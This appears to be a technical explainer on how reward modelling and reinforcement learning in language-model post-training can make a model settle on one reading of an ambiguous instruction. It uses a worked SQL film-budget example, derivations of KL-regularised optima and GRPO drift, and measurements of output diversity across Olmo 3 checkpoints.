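# Training language models on instructions that have several legitimate readings

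## What it means for an instruction to have several readings, and how models are trained to respond

An instruction to a language model is underspecified when it leaves open something that the correct output depends on. It then has two or more readings, which are interpretations that fit both the wording and the context but lead to different correct outputs. People often write such instructions, sometimes for brevity and sometimes without noticing, and a human listener usually fills the gap from shared background. How a language model handles the gap depends heavily on its training, much of which adjusts the model to raise a single score given to each response. The question is whether such training pushes a model toward one reading when others are just as legitimate and, if so, what developers can do about it.

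Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of a user who types into a film database: "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". English lets the user leave the reach of the budget open. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, does not. If the budget applies to both genres, the query needs this condition:

`(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20`

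If it applies only to thrillers, the brackets go, because SQL evaluates AND before OR:

`genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20`

A horror film that cost 5 million appears only in the second list. Both queries are correct SQL and faithful to the sentence.

The request comes from *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), a dataset of ambiguous database questions with a formal test for ambiguity. A question is ambiguous if it maps to at least two queries that return different results from a given database, ignoring differences in layout. The test depends on the database. If every horror film in it cost 20 million, the two film queries would return the same titles, and the request would not be ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata therefore generated databases from scratch in which the questions stay ambiguous, and for structural ambiguities like this one they ran the queries to confirm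 that the results differed.

Everyday questions can also have several readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The paper defines a reading by the reworded question that would express it. The reworded question must have exactly one answer, that answer must also be a valid answer to the original, and two rewordings with the same answer count as one. Assuming every valid answer has such a rewording, a question has as many readings as it has distinct correct answers. The paper also distinguishes the readings a question admits from those a particular model can reach. A model whose training data covered only the 2016 film could not give the 1967 answer, even with a better reward.

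Papers differ in how they use "ambiguous" and "underspecified". *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses "ambiguous" for requests where the user's intent is unclear and "underspecified" for requests that are clear but lack facts about the case, such as a patient's history. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, draws a similar distinction and reserves "underspecified" for tasks that nobody could complete without the missing information. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), ambiguity is a property of language, while underspecification also depends on context, so the same query can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. The broad definition at the top is closest to this last usage, and it also covers missing facts, since each possible value of a missing fact gives a different reading. The narrower distinction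 still matters in practice, because a model can show the user two readings of a film request but not every possible value of a missing delivery address, so in the second case the only sensible course is to ask.

### Unstated intent, disagreement and plain variety

An instruction can have several correct-looking outputs for three different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

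The film request is a case of unstated intent, because the user means one reading but hasn't said which. The model can ask, or it can return both lists and label each one. If it must guess silently, always choosing the most common reading works better than choosing at random in proportion to how often people mean each one. For example, if 70% of the people who type the request want the budget to cover both genres, a model that always takes that reading satisfies 70% of them. A model that picks it at random 70% of the time satisfies only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Even with the better strategy, 30% of users get the wrong list with no sign that the request was ambiguous.

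An instruction can also have several legitimate answers because people disagree over values. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes disputes among reasonable people that facts cannot resolve, because part of the dispute is over which facts matter. Someone who asks whether it is acceptable to smack a dog may have worded the question clearly, and asking for clarification would at most reveal which answer they would like to hear. Methods for handling such disagreement are called pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts their objectives into showing the range of views, following a stated view, and matching how often each view occurs in a population. Matching frequencies serves one person with one intent poorly, but it makes sense when the aim is to represent a population, as does keeping a separate score for each group instead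 of averaging the scores into one.

Some tasks have many equally good solutions. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, contrast "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be right on one understanding of the question, with "How should I organize my desk?", where a hundred pieces of advice can all be good. They consider a question ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be correct under a single interpretation. For the desk question, any good answer will do, and asking for clarification mostly wastes the user's time. Variety is still useful, since a person who asks five times probably wants five ideas, but a model that gives the same sound advice each time has not misread the question. A drop in the variety of a model's outputs is therefore evidence that it has lost a reading only if the outputs that disappeared belonged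 to a different reading.

### What instructions leave open

Question answering is where researchers have catalogued the gaps most thoroughly. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort them into six kinds, plus a remainder:

| What is open | Example | Why the answer varies |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | It depends on the year |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Several characters share the name |
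| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The films of 1982, 1999 and 2014 had different actresses |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle would all answer it |
| Wording | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | The user may want a translation or a cultural symbol |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | Air dates differ between the US and the UK |

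The film request is ambiguous in its wording. Linguists would call this an attachment ambiguity, because the phrase "with a 20M budget" could attach to more than one part of the sentence. *AMBROSIA* contains two other types. "What activities does each gym offer?" can be a request for the classes all gyms share or for a separate list per gym. A question about a "banking institution" may refer to the bank, the branch or both.

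Such questions are common. The usual reference is AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset built on real search queries. Su and Cardie restate its main finding that over half of the questions were underspecified and had several plausible answers. In their random sample of 1,000 questions from the dataset, 575 are labeled "ambiguous", and these break down into 2,460 more specific questions, a little over four each.

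The figure is probably somewhat too high. Lee and colleagues applied their conflict test to questions from the same source and found 206 that earlier methods had wrongly flagged as ambiguous. One question was where the oldest bristlecone pine stands, and the recorded answers were a peak, a state and a country, all correct for the same tree. The First World War question in the table isn't ambiguous by that test either, and Su and Cardie report that human annotators often cite scope. "Over half" therefore includes questions whose answers differ only in level of detail, along with those whose readings really conflict, though this doesn't make underspecified questions rare.

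### How post-training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Everything done afterwards to shape its behaviour is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

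Training a model to respond to instructions begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model examples of instructions with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses. The objective is still prediction, so if some writers took the film request one way and some the other, the model would in principle learn both readings, roughly in the proportions in which they occur in the training set.

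Next, people mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the scalar reward. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards, $r_A - r_B$. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

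Those choices reflect all the kinds of disagreement described above, but the causes aren't labelled. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples they sorted by cause, underspecified prompts played a part in 20% and 22% of the disagreements, respectively. For example, one prompt was only "Pretend you are a postgresql server". In one response the model introduced itself as a server, while in the other it displayed a database prompt and waited for input. Preferences about response length played a part in more of the disagreements (38% and 44%), and taste, refusals and plain errors made up much of the rest, often in combination. Developers commonly take a majority vote over the annotators before training, which discards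 the disagreement.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The model being trained generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

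where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response that the policy $\pi$ generates, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model and charges for the distance at a rate β, so a larger β means a stronger tie to the starting point. Developers include it because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes.

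Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Lambert attributes its spread to a few breakthrough models, including Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, which depended on finding a lower learning rate, meaning smaller steps in training.

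The newest addition to training is the verifiable reward, which replaces the reward model with a check. For mathematics, the check compares the final answer with a stored one, and for code it runs tests. For the film request, it would run the generated SQL and compare the result with that of the stored query. If the training set contains only the both-genres query, a correctly written thrillers-only query scores zero. The concern is realistic, since Saparina and Lapata point out in *AMBROSIA* that existing benchmarks for generating SQL often link an ambiguous question to just one query.

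GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm for such rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains how it differs from its predecessor PPO, which needed an additional large network to estimate how good a response was likely to be. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight queries for the film request, and six use the stored reading and score 1 while two use the other and score 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the six gets a weight of about +0.58 and each of the two about −1.73. The update makes the six more likely and the two less likely. Once all eight score the same, the weights are zero and the prompt no longer contributes to the update.

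The original GRPO keeps the KL penalty. DAPO, a later variant, drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. The open model Olmo 3 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning (*Olmo 3*, 2025). According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its reasoning version used about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO, then a form of GRPO with verifiable rewards, about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. Lambert reports that several 2026 models were made by training a number of specialists with reinforcement learning, each in its own domain, and then merging their skills into one final model.

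### What a model can do with an open point

A model can respond to the film request by picking one reading and returning one list. This is a silent choice if the model doesn't tell the user that the request had other readings. The ten models that Su and Cardie tested on AmbigQA, none of them recent, nearly always answered this way. A model can instead ask a question, such as whether the budget applies to both genres, but this adds another round of conversation.

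A model can also answer several readings in one response. For many questions, it can answer them all in a paragraph. SQL has no natural way to combine two conflicting queries into one, so Saparina and Lapata have the model state each reading briefly and write a separate query beneath it. The usual measure of such a response is coverage, the share of legitimate readings for which it contains a correct output.

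Finally, the model can choose different readings on different runs, so the same request sometimes yields the both-genres query and sometimes the thrillers-only query. If nearly all of the probability goes to outputs that fit one reading although others are legitimate, the policy has collapsed onto that reading. A user who sends the request once sees a single list either way, so telling the two cases apart requires running the same request many times and counting how often each reading appears.

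## How a single reward number favours one reading

Several steps between a rater's judgement and the finished model can reduce the probability of a less common reading. Each rater judges responses by the reading they have in mind. The reward model merges those judgements into one score, and reinforcement learning turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. Even when two readings earn the same score, training can drift toward the one the model already produced more often.

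### Scoring: one number from raters who read differently

Suppose raters compare two responses to the film request. Some raters think the budget covers both genres, and others think it covers only thrillers. The reward model receives the request, the two responses and the rater's choice, but not the reading behind the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Its examples include a rater's income, the objective a rater was told to apply, and differences in how raters interpret the labelling instructions. A rater's reading of the user's request also fits this definition.

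In their model, a response $a$ has a utility $u(a,z)$ that depends on the hidden context $z$. The reward model can learn only from $p(a,b)$, the overall share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Each response then has a Borda count, named after a voting rule that awards candidates points for their place on each ballot:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the pool of responses. The Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers $a$ to another response in the pool. The theorem says that standard preference learning gives $a$ a higher reward than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from the pool, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

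Suppose 60% of raters read the budget in the film request as covering both genres, and 40% read it as covering only thrillers. Response A is the list for the first reading, and response B is the list for the second. Response C gives both lists with labels, or asks which one the user wants. Each rater gives a value of 1 to the list for their own reading, 0.8 to C and 0 to the other list.

| Response | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average win rate against the other two | Average utility |
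|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both genres | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: thrillers only | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C: covers both or asks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons. C beats B in 60% and A in 40%, so its average win rate is 50%, compared with 60% for A. The reward model therefore ranks A first, although C serves the raters better on average. If a share $m$ of raters holds the first reading, A's win rate is $m$ and C's is always 50%, so A ranks first with any majority.

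The reward model goes wrong here because comparisons record which response a rater prefers but not by how much. If every rater valued C at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the rankings and comparisons would all stay the same, but C would have the lowest average utility of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on customer feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

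Disagreement among raters doesn't distort the learned ranking if hidden context only adds independent noise with the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. In that case, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Ordinary carelessness might produce roughly this kind of noise. Different readings don't, because the same hidden fact that makes A useful to a rater makes B useless, while C is equally useful either way.

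The outcome depends on the number of readings. Suppose the request had three equally common readings, with a direct answer to each and an answer C that covers all three. Two thirds of raters would then prefer C to any given direct answer. If raters are indifferent between two wrong answers, C's average win rate is 0.67 and each direct answer's is 0.44. If the readings were not equally common, a direct answer would have a higher average win rate than C only if more than 60% of raters held its reading. So the bias against covering several readings is strongest when there are exactly two and one has a modest majority.

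The winner also depends on which responses the raters see. In the two-reading example, developers could add a wordier version of C that every rater ranks just below C and above the direct answer to the other reading. A would still beat every rival in 60% of comparisons, but C would beat the wordier version every time, which would raise C's average to 0.67 and put it first. Developers who generate several clarifying or multi-answer responses for comparison can therefore change which response wins, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

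Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of Borda counts. In the original example, if the 40% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, C's win rate would rise to 0.7, putting C ahead of A. The example does not show whether raters do this in practice.

Two experiments in the same paper support the theory. In a synthetic one, options had utilities from 0 to 1, but for those at 0.8 or above, a hidden coin flip either doubled the utility or reduced it to zero. These options still had the highest average utility, but the learned scores followed the Borda count, which puts them around the middle. The other experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. It measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful response to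 a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model trained on the helpfulness data alone did so on 52.4% of prompts, and one trained on the harmlessness data alone did so on 3.7%. A model trained on both, without labels distinguishing them, did so on 25.1%, which matches neither group of judgements. The hidden context in this experiment was the rating objective, so the result shows that real data can produce the effect, but not how strong the effect is for ambiguous requests.

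### Optimisation: from a small gap to a large one

A reward model that ranks A first need not produce a policy that always answers A. That depends on how reinforcement learning trades reward against the KL penalty, and for the standard objective the answer has an exact formula. For one prompt, the objective from the previous section becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

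Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ combines the two sums:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log \pi(y) - \log\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)\right]$$

The expression inside the second logarithm isn't yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

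The last term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible policy is therefore $\pi^*$. This is the target distribution, the one that perfect optimisation would reach. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on the ratio of two responses in it, since $Z$ then cancels:

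$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

The relative probability of two responses depends exponentially on their reward gap divided by β. If two responses start out equally likely, a gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001, a reportedly common setting, makes the higher-reward response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

Suppose the film request has only two possible responses, A and B, which the reference model gives equal probability, and 60% of raters prefer A. The reward model fits this split when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The odds of A over B in the target distribution are then $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1, A gets 60% of the probability, the same as its share among raters. At β = 0.1, the odds rise to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and A gets 98.3%.

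Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state this as a general proposition in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two responses, the optimal policy gives that response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, p^{1/\beta}$. The result also applies to DPO. They report that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split gives the majority's response a probability of 99.9999%.

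Majority voting widens the split before training starts. Suppose five raters from the 60/40 population judge each pair and the developers keep only the majority's choice. A then wins about 68% of the pairs, and its share at β = 0.1 rises from 98.3% to 99.95%. With verifiable rewards, there may be no raters. If the stored answer fits only the first reading, A scores 1 and B scores 0, and A's share at β = 0.1 is 99.995%. The table gives A's share in the target distribution for these cases, including one where the reference model strongly favours B at the start.

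| Feedback | Reward gap | β = 1, even start | β = 0.1, even start | β = 0.1, A starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters split 60/40 for A | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| Majority of five such raters | 0.77 | 68% | 99.95% | 99.6% |
| Raters split 80/20 for A | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| Stored answer fits only A | 1 | 73% | 99.995% | 99.96% |
| Check accepts A and B | 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |

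Setting β to 1 protects minority readings, but it protects bad responses too. If 90% of raters prefer a correct query to a broken one, a policy that starts out equally likely to write either will still write the broken one a tenth of the time when β = 1. Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which both keeps the policy close to the reference model and rewards it for spreading its probability. A single β sets the strength of both effects, so a value low enough to allow much learning leaves little reward for spread. Their proposed objective weights the two effects separately. They also concede that favouring the majority can help when disagreement comes from random error, because it cancels out mistakes as a vote would. Their experiments used HH-RLHF, where raters disagree on 37% of pairs and much of the disagreement is probably noise.

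Favouring the more common reading also works well when the model guesses without telling the user, and a policy that chooses that reading 98.3% of the time loses almost nothing compared with always choosing it. The loss is greater when C is also an option. A standard reward model fitted to the three-response example scores A about 0.27 above C and 0.54 above B. Starting from equal probabilities and with β = 0.1, the optimal policy for this reward gives A 93.4% of the time, C 6.2% and B 0.4%. Because the reward model wrongly ranks A above C, even this optimal policy has an average utility of only 0.61, compared with 0.60 for choosing among the three at random and 0.80 for always giving C.

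Slocum and colleagues also have a formula for more than two responses, but it doesn't apply here because it requires preferences that fit a standard ranking model. In that model, a response's probability depends on the share of raters who like it best. No rater likes C best, so the formula would give it a probability of zero.

#### The starting model and the form of the penalty

In the last column of the table, the reference model gives A a probability of only 10%. Whether training can overcome such a preference depends on β. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two responses end up equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. For a 60/40 split in favour of A and a reference model that favours B nine to one, this happens at β ≈ 0.18. The final policy still prefers B if β is larger than this, and prefers A if it is smaller.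 In one of their simulations, the same condition predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.13, and the preferred answer changed between 0.15 and 0.10. A model can therefore end up preferring a reading that most raters reject, if its initial preference was strong enough and β is large enough to preserve it.

When a check accepts both readings, the reward gap is zero and β drops out of the formula. Training removes the failures and leaves the odds between correct answers unchanged. A model that writes the both-genres query 45% of the time, the thrillers-only query 5% and a faulty query otherwise would end near 90% and 10%. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the objective, because reinforcement learning with equal rewards never makes the rarer correct answer more likely relative to the common one, however small β is. The criticism is fair if the aim is an even spread, although the imbalance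 existed before reinforcement learning started.

Their title suggests a stronger result than the formula supports in every case. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives every output some probability if the reference model does. Both claims are mathematically correct, but with a stored answer and β = 0.1, B's remaining probability is about one in 22,000, which a user who wanted the thrillers-only list couldn't distinguish from zero.

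The direction of the penalty also matters. The usual penalty measures the distance from the policy to the reference model, but it can also be measured the other way, as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect have been estimating this second version by accident. They derive a different optimum for it, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the stored-answer case with an even start and β = 0.1, A gets about 95% and B about 5%, so B would appear once in 21 requests instead of once in 22,000. The policy still strongly favours A, but repeated sampling could recover the other reading. This version also preserves the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers.

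### Training: how equal rewards can still drift apart

The formula describes the end point of training and holds only with a penalty. Some reasoning models, including the one from Olmo 3, are trained without one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that with a verifiable reward and no penalty, every policy that produces only accepted answers is equally optimal. If the check accepts both film queries, a policy scores 1 whether it always writes A, always writes B or mixes them in any proportion. The objective does not favour any of these policies, so the result depends on the path that training takes.

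Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe that path for a simplified policy. The policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each outcome, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in very small steps. Each logit then changes at the rate

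$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. The difference $a_i = r_i - \bar r$ is the outcome's advantage. The factor $p_i$ appears because the policy learns from its own samples, so it receives more feedback on outcomes it already produces often. Subtracting the equation for one outcome from that for another gives their theorem:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

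Let the policy write A 50% of the time, B 30% and a faulty query 20%, and let the check accept both A and B. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. A's term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The logarithm of the ratio between them therefore grows at a rate of 0.04, although the two queries earn the same reward. Following the equation forward gives these values:

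| Faulty queries | A's share of the correct queries | Rate at which the log-ratio grows | Training time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.5% | 0.040 | 0 |
| 5% | 70% | 0.019 | 12 |
| 1% | 79% | 0.006 | 61 |
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.001 | 315 |

The drift slows because the advantage of a correct answer equals the share of failures. Once the policy hardly ever fails, a correct answer is barely better than average, so training reinforces it only slightly. In this idealised setting the drift never stops, but moving from 79% to 88% takes about four times as long as all the earlier drift.

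That is a milder result than the general account in Sinha and colleagues, in which the ratio grows exponentially until one outcome has nearly all the probability. They treat the advantages as if they could stay constant, whereas with equal rewards the advantages shrink as the policy improves. They shrink more slowly under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, GRPO's weight on a correct answer falls roughly with the square root of the failure rate. When failures drop from 20% to 1%, the plain advantage falls to a twentieth of its starting value, but GRPO's weight falls only to a fifth.

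Real training also uses small random samples. Lochab and colleagues show that under GRPO the more common of two correct answers receives larger expected updates because it appears more often in each group. The rarer answer may then stop appearing. At a probability of 1%, it appears in about 8% of groups of eight responses, and at 0.1% in fewer than 1%. When it is absent, it receives no reward, and the updates that raise the probability of other answers lower its own. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly concludes that correct solutions that were already likely under the starting model are more likely to gain probability, and gain more of it.

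Lochab and colleagues checked the mechanism in a small simulation where three of the possible outputs were correct and every probability was visible throughout training. GRPO concentrated on the correct output that started with the highest probability. When all the outputs started with equal probability, chance differences in the samples gave one correct output a lead, and training amplified it. Sinha and colleagues used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO found both early on but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with 35 paths, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. Something similar could happen with the film request if one reading had many more acceptable SQL queries than the other. Both experiments are far simpler than a language model, where an update on one prompt also changes the responses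 to others. This could speed up the loss of a reading or bring it back.

#### Why the penalty changes the end point

The drift is consistent with the earlier result that equal rewards leave the odds unchanged, because that result depends on a KL penalty and the drift occurs without one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a policy that chooses among several equally good options and one bad option. Without a penalty, the policy ends up choosing a single good option under both GRPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. With a KL penalty added to REINFORCE, the good options end in the same proportions in which they began.

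With the penalty, the policy is in effect trained on a corrected reward, $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. If A gains on B beyond their original odds, A's corrected reward falls below B's, and training pushes A back. The corrected rewards are equal only when A and B return to their original odds. Sinha and colleagues say that their drift equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective, so the equation no longer describes the whole update. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that a penalty opposes the drift but argue that it needs careful tuning.

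In practice, a weak KL penalty may not be enough to keep a model giving more than one valid answer. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and any other output earned 0. They ran plain KL-regularised training several times with a range of weak penalties, and in all but one run the model gave only one answer by the end. Usually this was 1, which the starting model already preferred.

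The experiment is presented as support for the analysis of the target distribution, but it fits the account of drift at least as well. With equal rewards, the target keeps the starting model's odds, so it cannot explain the runs that apparently ended on 2. A likely reason for those runs is that the restoring force is proportional to β. When β is 0.01 or less, random differences between samples can carry the policy a long way before the penalty has much effect. Once one answer has stopped appearing in the samples, the penalty also does little to restore it, because the algorithm estimates the penalty from those same samples.

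### What decides whether a reading disappears

Collapse onto one reading therefore results from particular choices in the data and the training setup. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a similar point about the target distribution, which depends jointly on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. For ambiguous instructions, the most important choice may come earlier, when someone decides which answers the data will accept. Storing a query for only one reading creates a reward gap of 1, as large as if 73% of raters had preferred that reading. This happens even if users are evenly divided, and no rater ever sees the alternative. Accepting both queries removes the gap, but a model that starts with a strong preference for one reading will keep that preference, and may strengthen it if trained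 without a penalty.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio of the reward gap to β enters the formula. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A reader who knows that β = 0.1 therefore can't tell how strongly training favours the majority without also knowing the scale of the rewards. Training time matters too, since a run that stops early may never get close to the target distribution. We can only find out how much variety finished models lose by measuring it.

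The calculations above score each answer separately, so a response that covers both readings gets no credit for doing so unless raters happen to prefer it. Using a single number does not itself cause the problem, because a scalar reward can also score a whole set of answers by how many readings it covers. If a response with both film queries earned 1 and a response with only one earned 0.5, the same formula, with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities for A, B and C, would give C a probability of 98.7%.

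## Whether trained models settle on one reading: the measurements

Most studies of this question measure how much a model's outputs vary when it answers the same prompt many times. Variety of wording or ideas is easier to measure than variety of readings, but one can change without the other. A model that always applies the film budget to both genres can still write the query in many ways. Conversely, queries for the two readings may differ only by a pair of brackets.

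*The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a common shortcut, which is to group answers by shared wording. Two answers go into the same group if the overlap between their pairs of neighbouring words reaches 40%. Split at the spaces, the conditions for the two readings of the film request share 7 of 12 distinct pairs, or 58%, so they would land in the same group. The both-genres condition could also take this form:

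`budget = 20 AND genre IN ('Horror', 'Thriller')`

It returns exactly the same films as the original version but shares only 2 of 15 pairs (13%) with it, so the method would put these two in different groups. The method would therefore miss a real difference in reading and report one that doesn't exist.

By this measure, post-training made the wording of answers much more uniform. The test used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For each question, ten answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B formed 9.26 groups on average, and ten from the post-trained version formed 3.58. All ten fell into a single group for 1% of the questions before post-training and 28.5% after. These figures can't show whether the model stopped giving any particular reading.

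### Where one model family loses variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced the loss of output diversity stage by stage. They used Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, and compared 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, all descended from one base model. The Think models learn to reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which covered summaries, code, mathematics, instruction following, stories and contested questions about values. For the Think models, the measurements cover only the final answers.

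The study used four measures. The first tracks wording by counting distinct word sequences. The main measure is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The third converts the same distances into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16. The last uses a classifier that predicts whether sentences contradict each other, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement.

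The table shows the average change in the main measure at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both full routes reduce the effective number of different answers from about 3.4 to about 1.8. They lose the variety at different stages, probably in large part because of their training data. For supervised fine-tuning, the Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. On the median task, it regained 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost. Supervised fine-tuning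 therefore reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the collapse. Their comparison can't show which feature of the data matters most, because the datasets differed in more than their range of sources, for example in whether they included reasoning.

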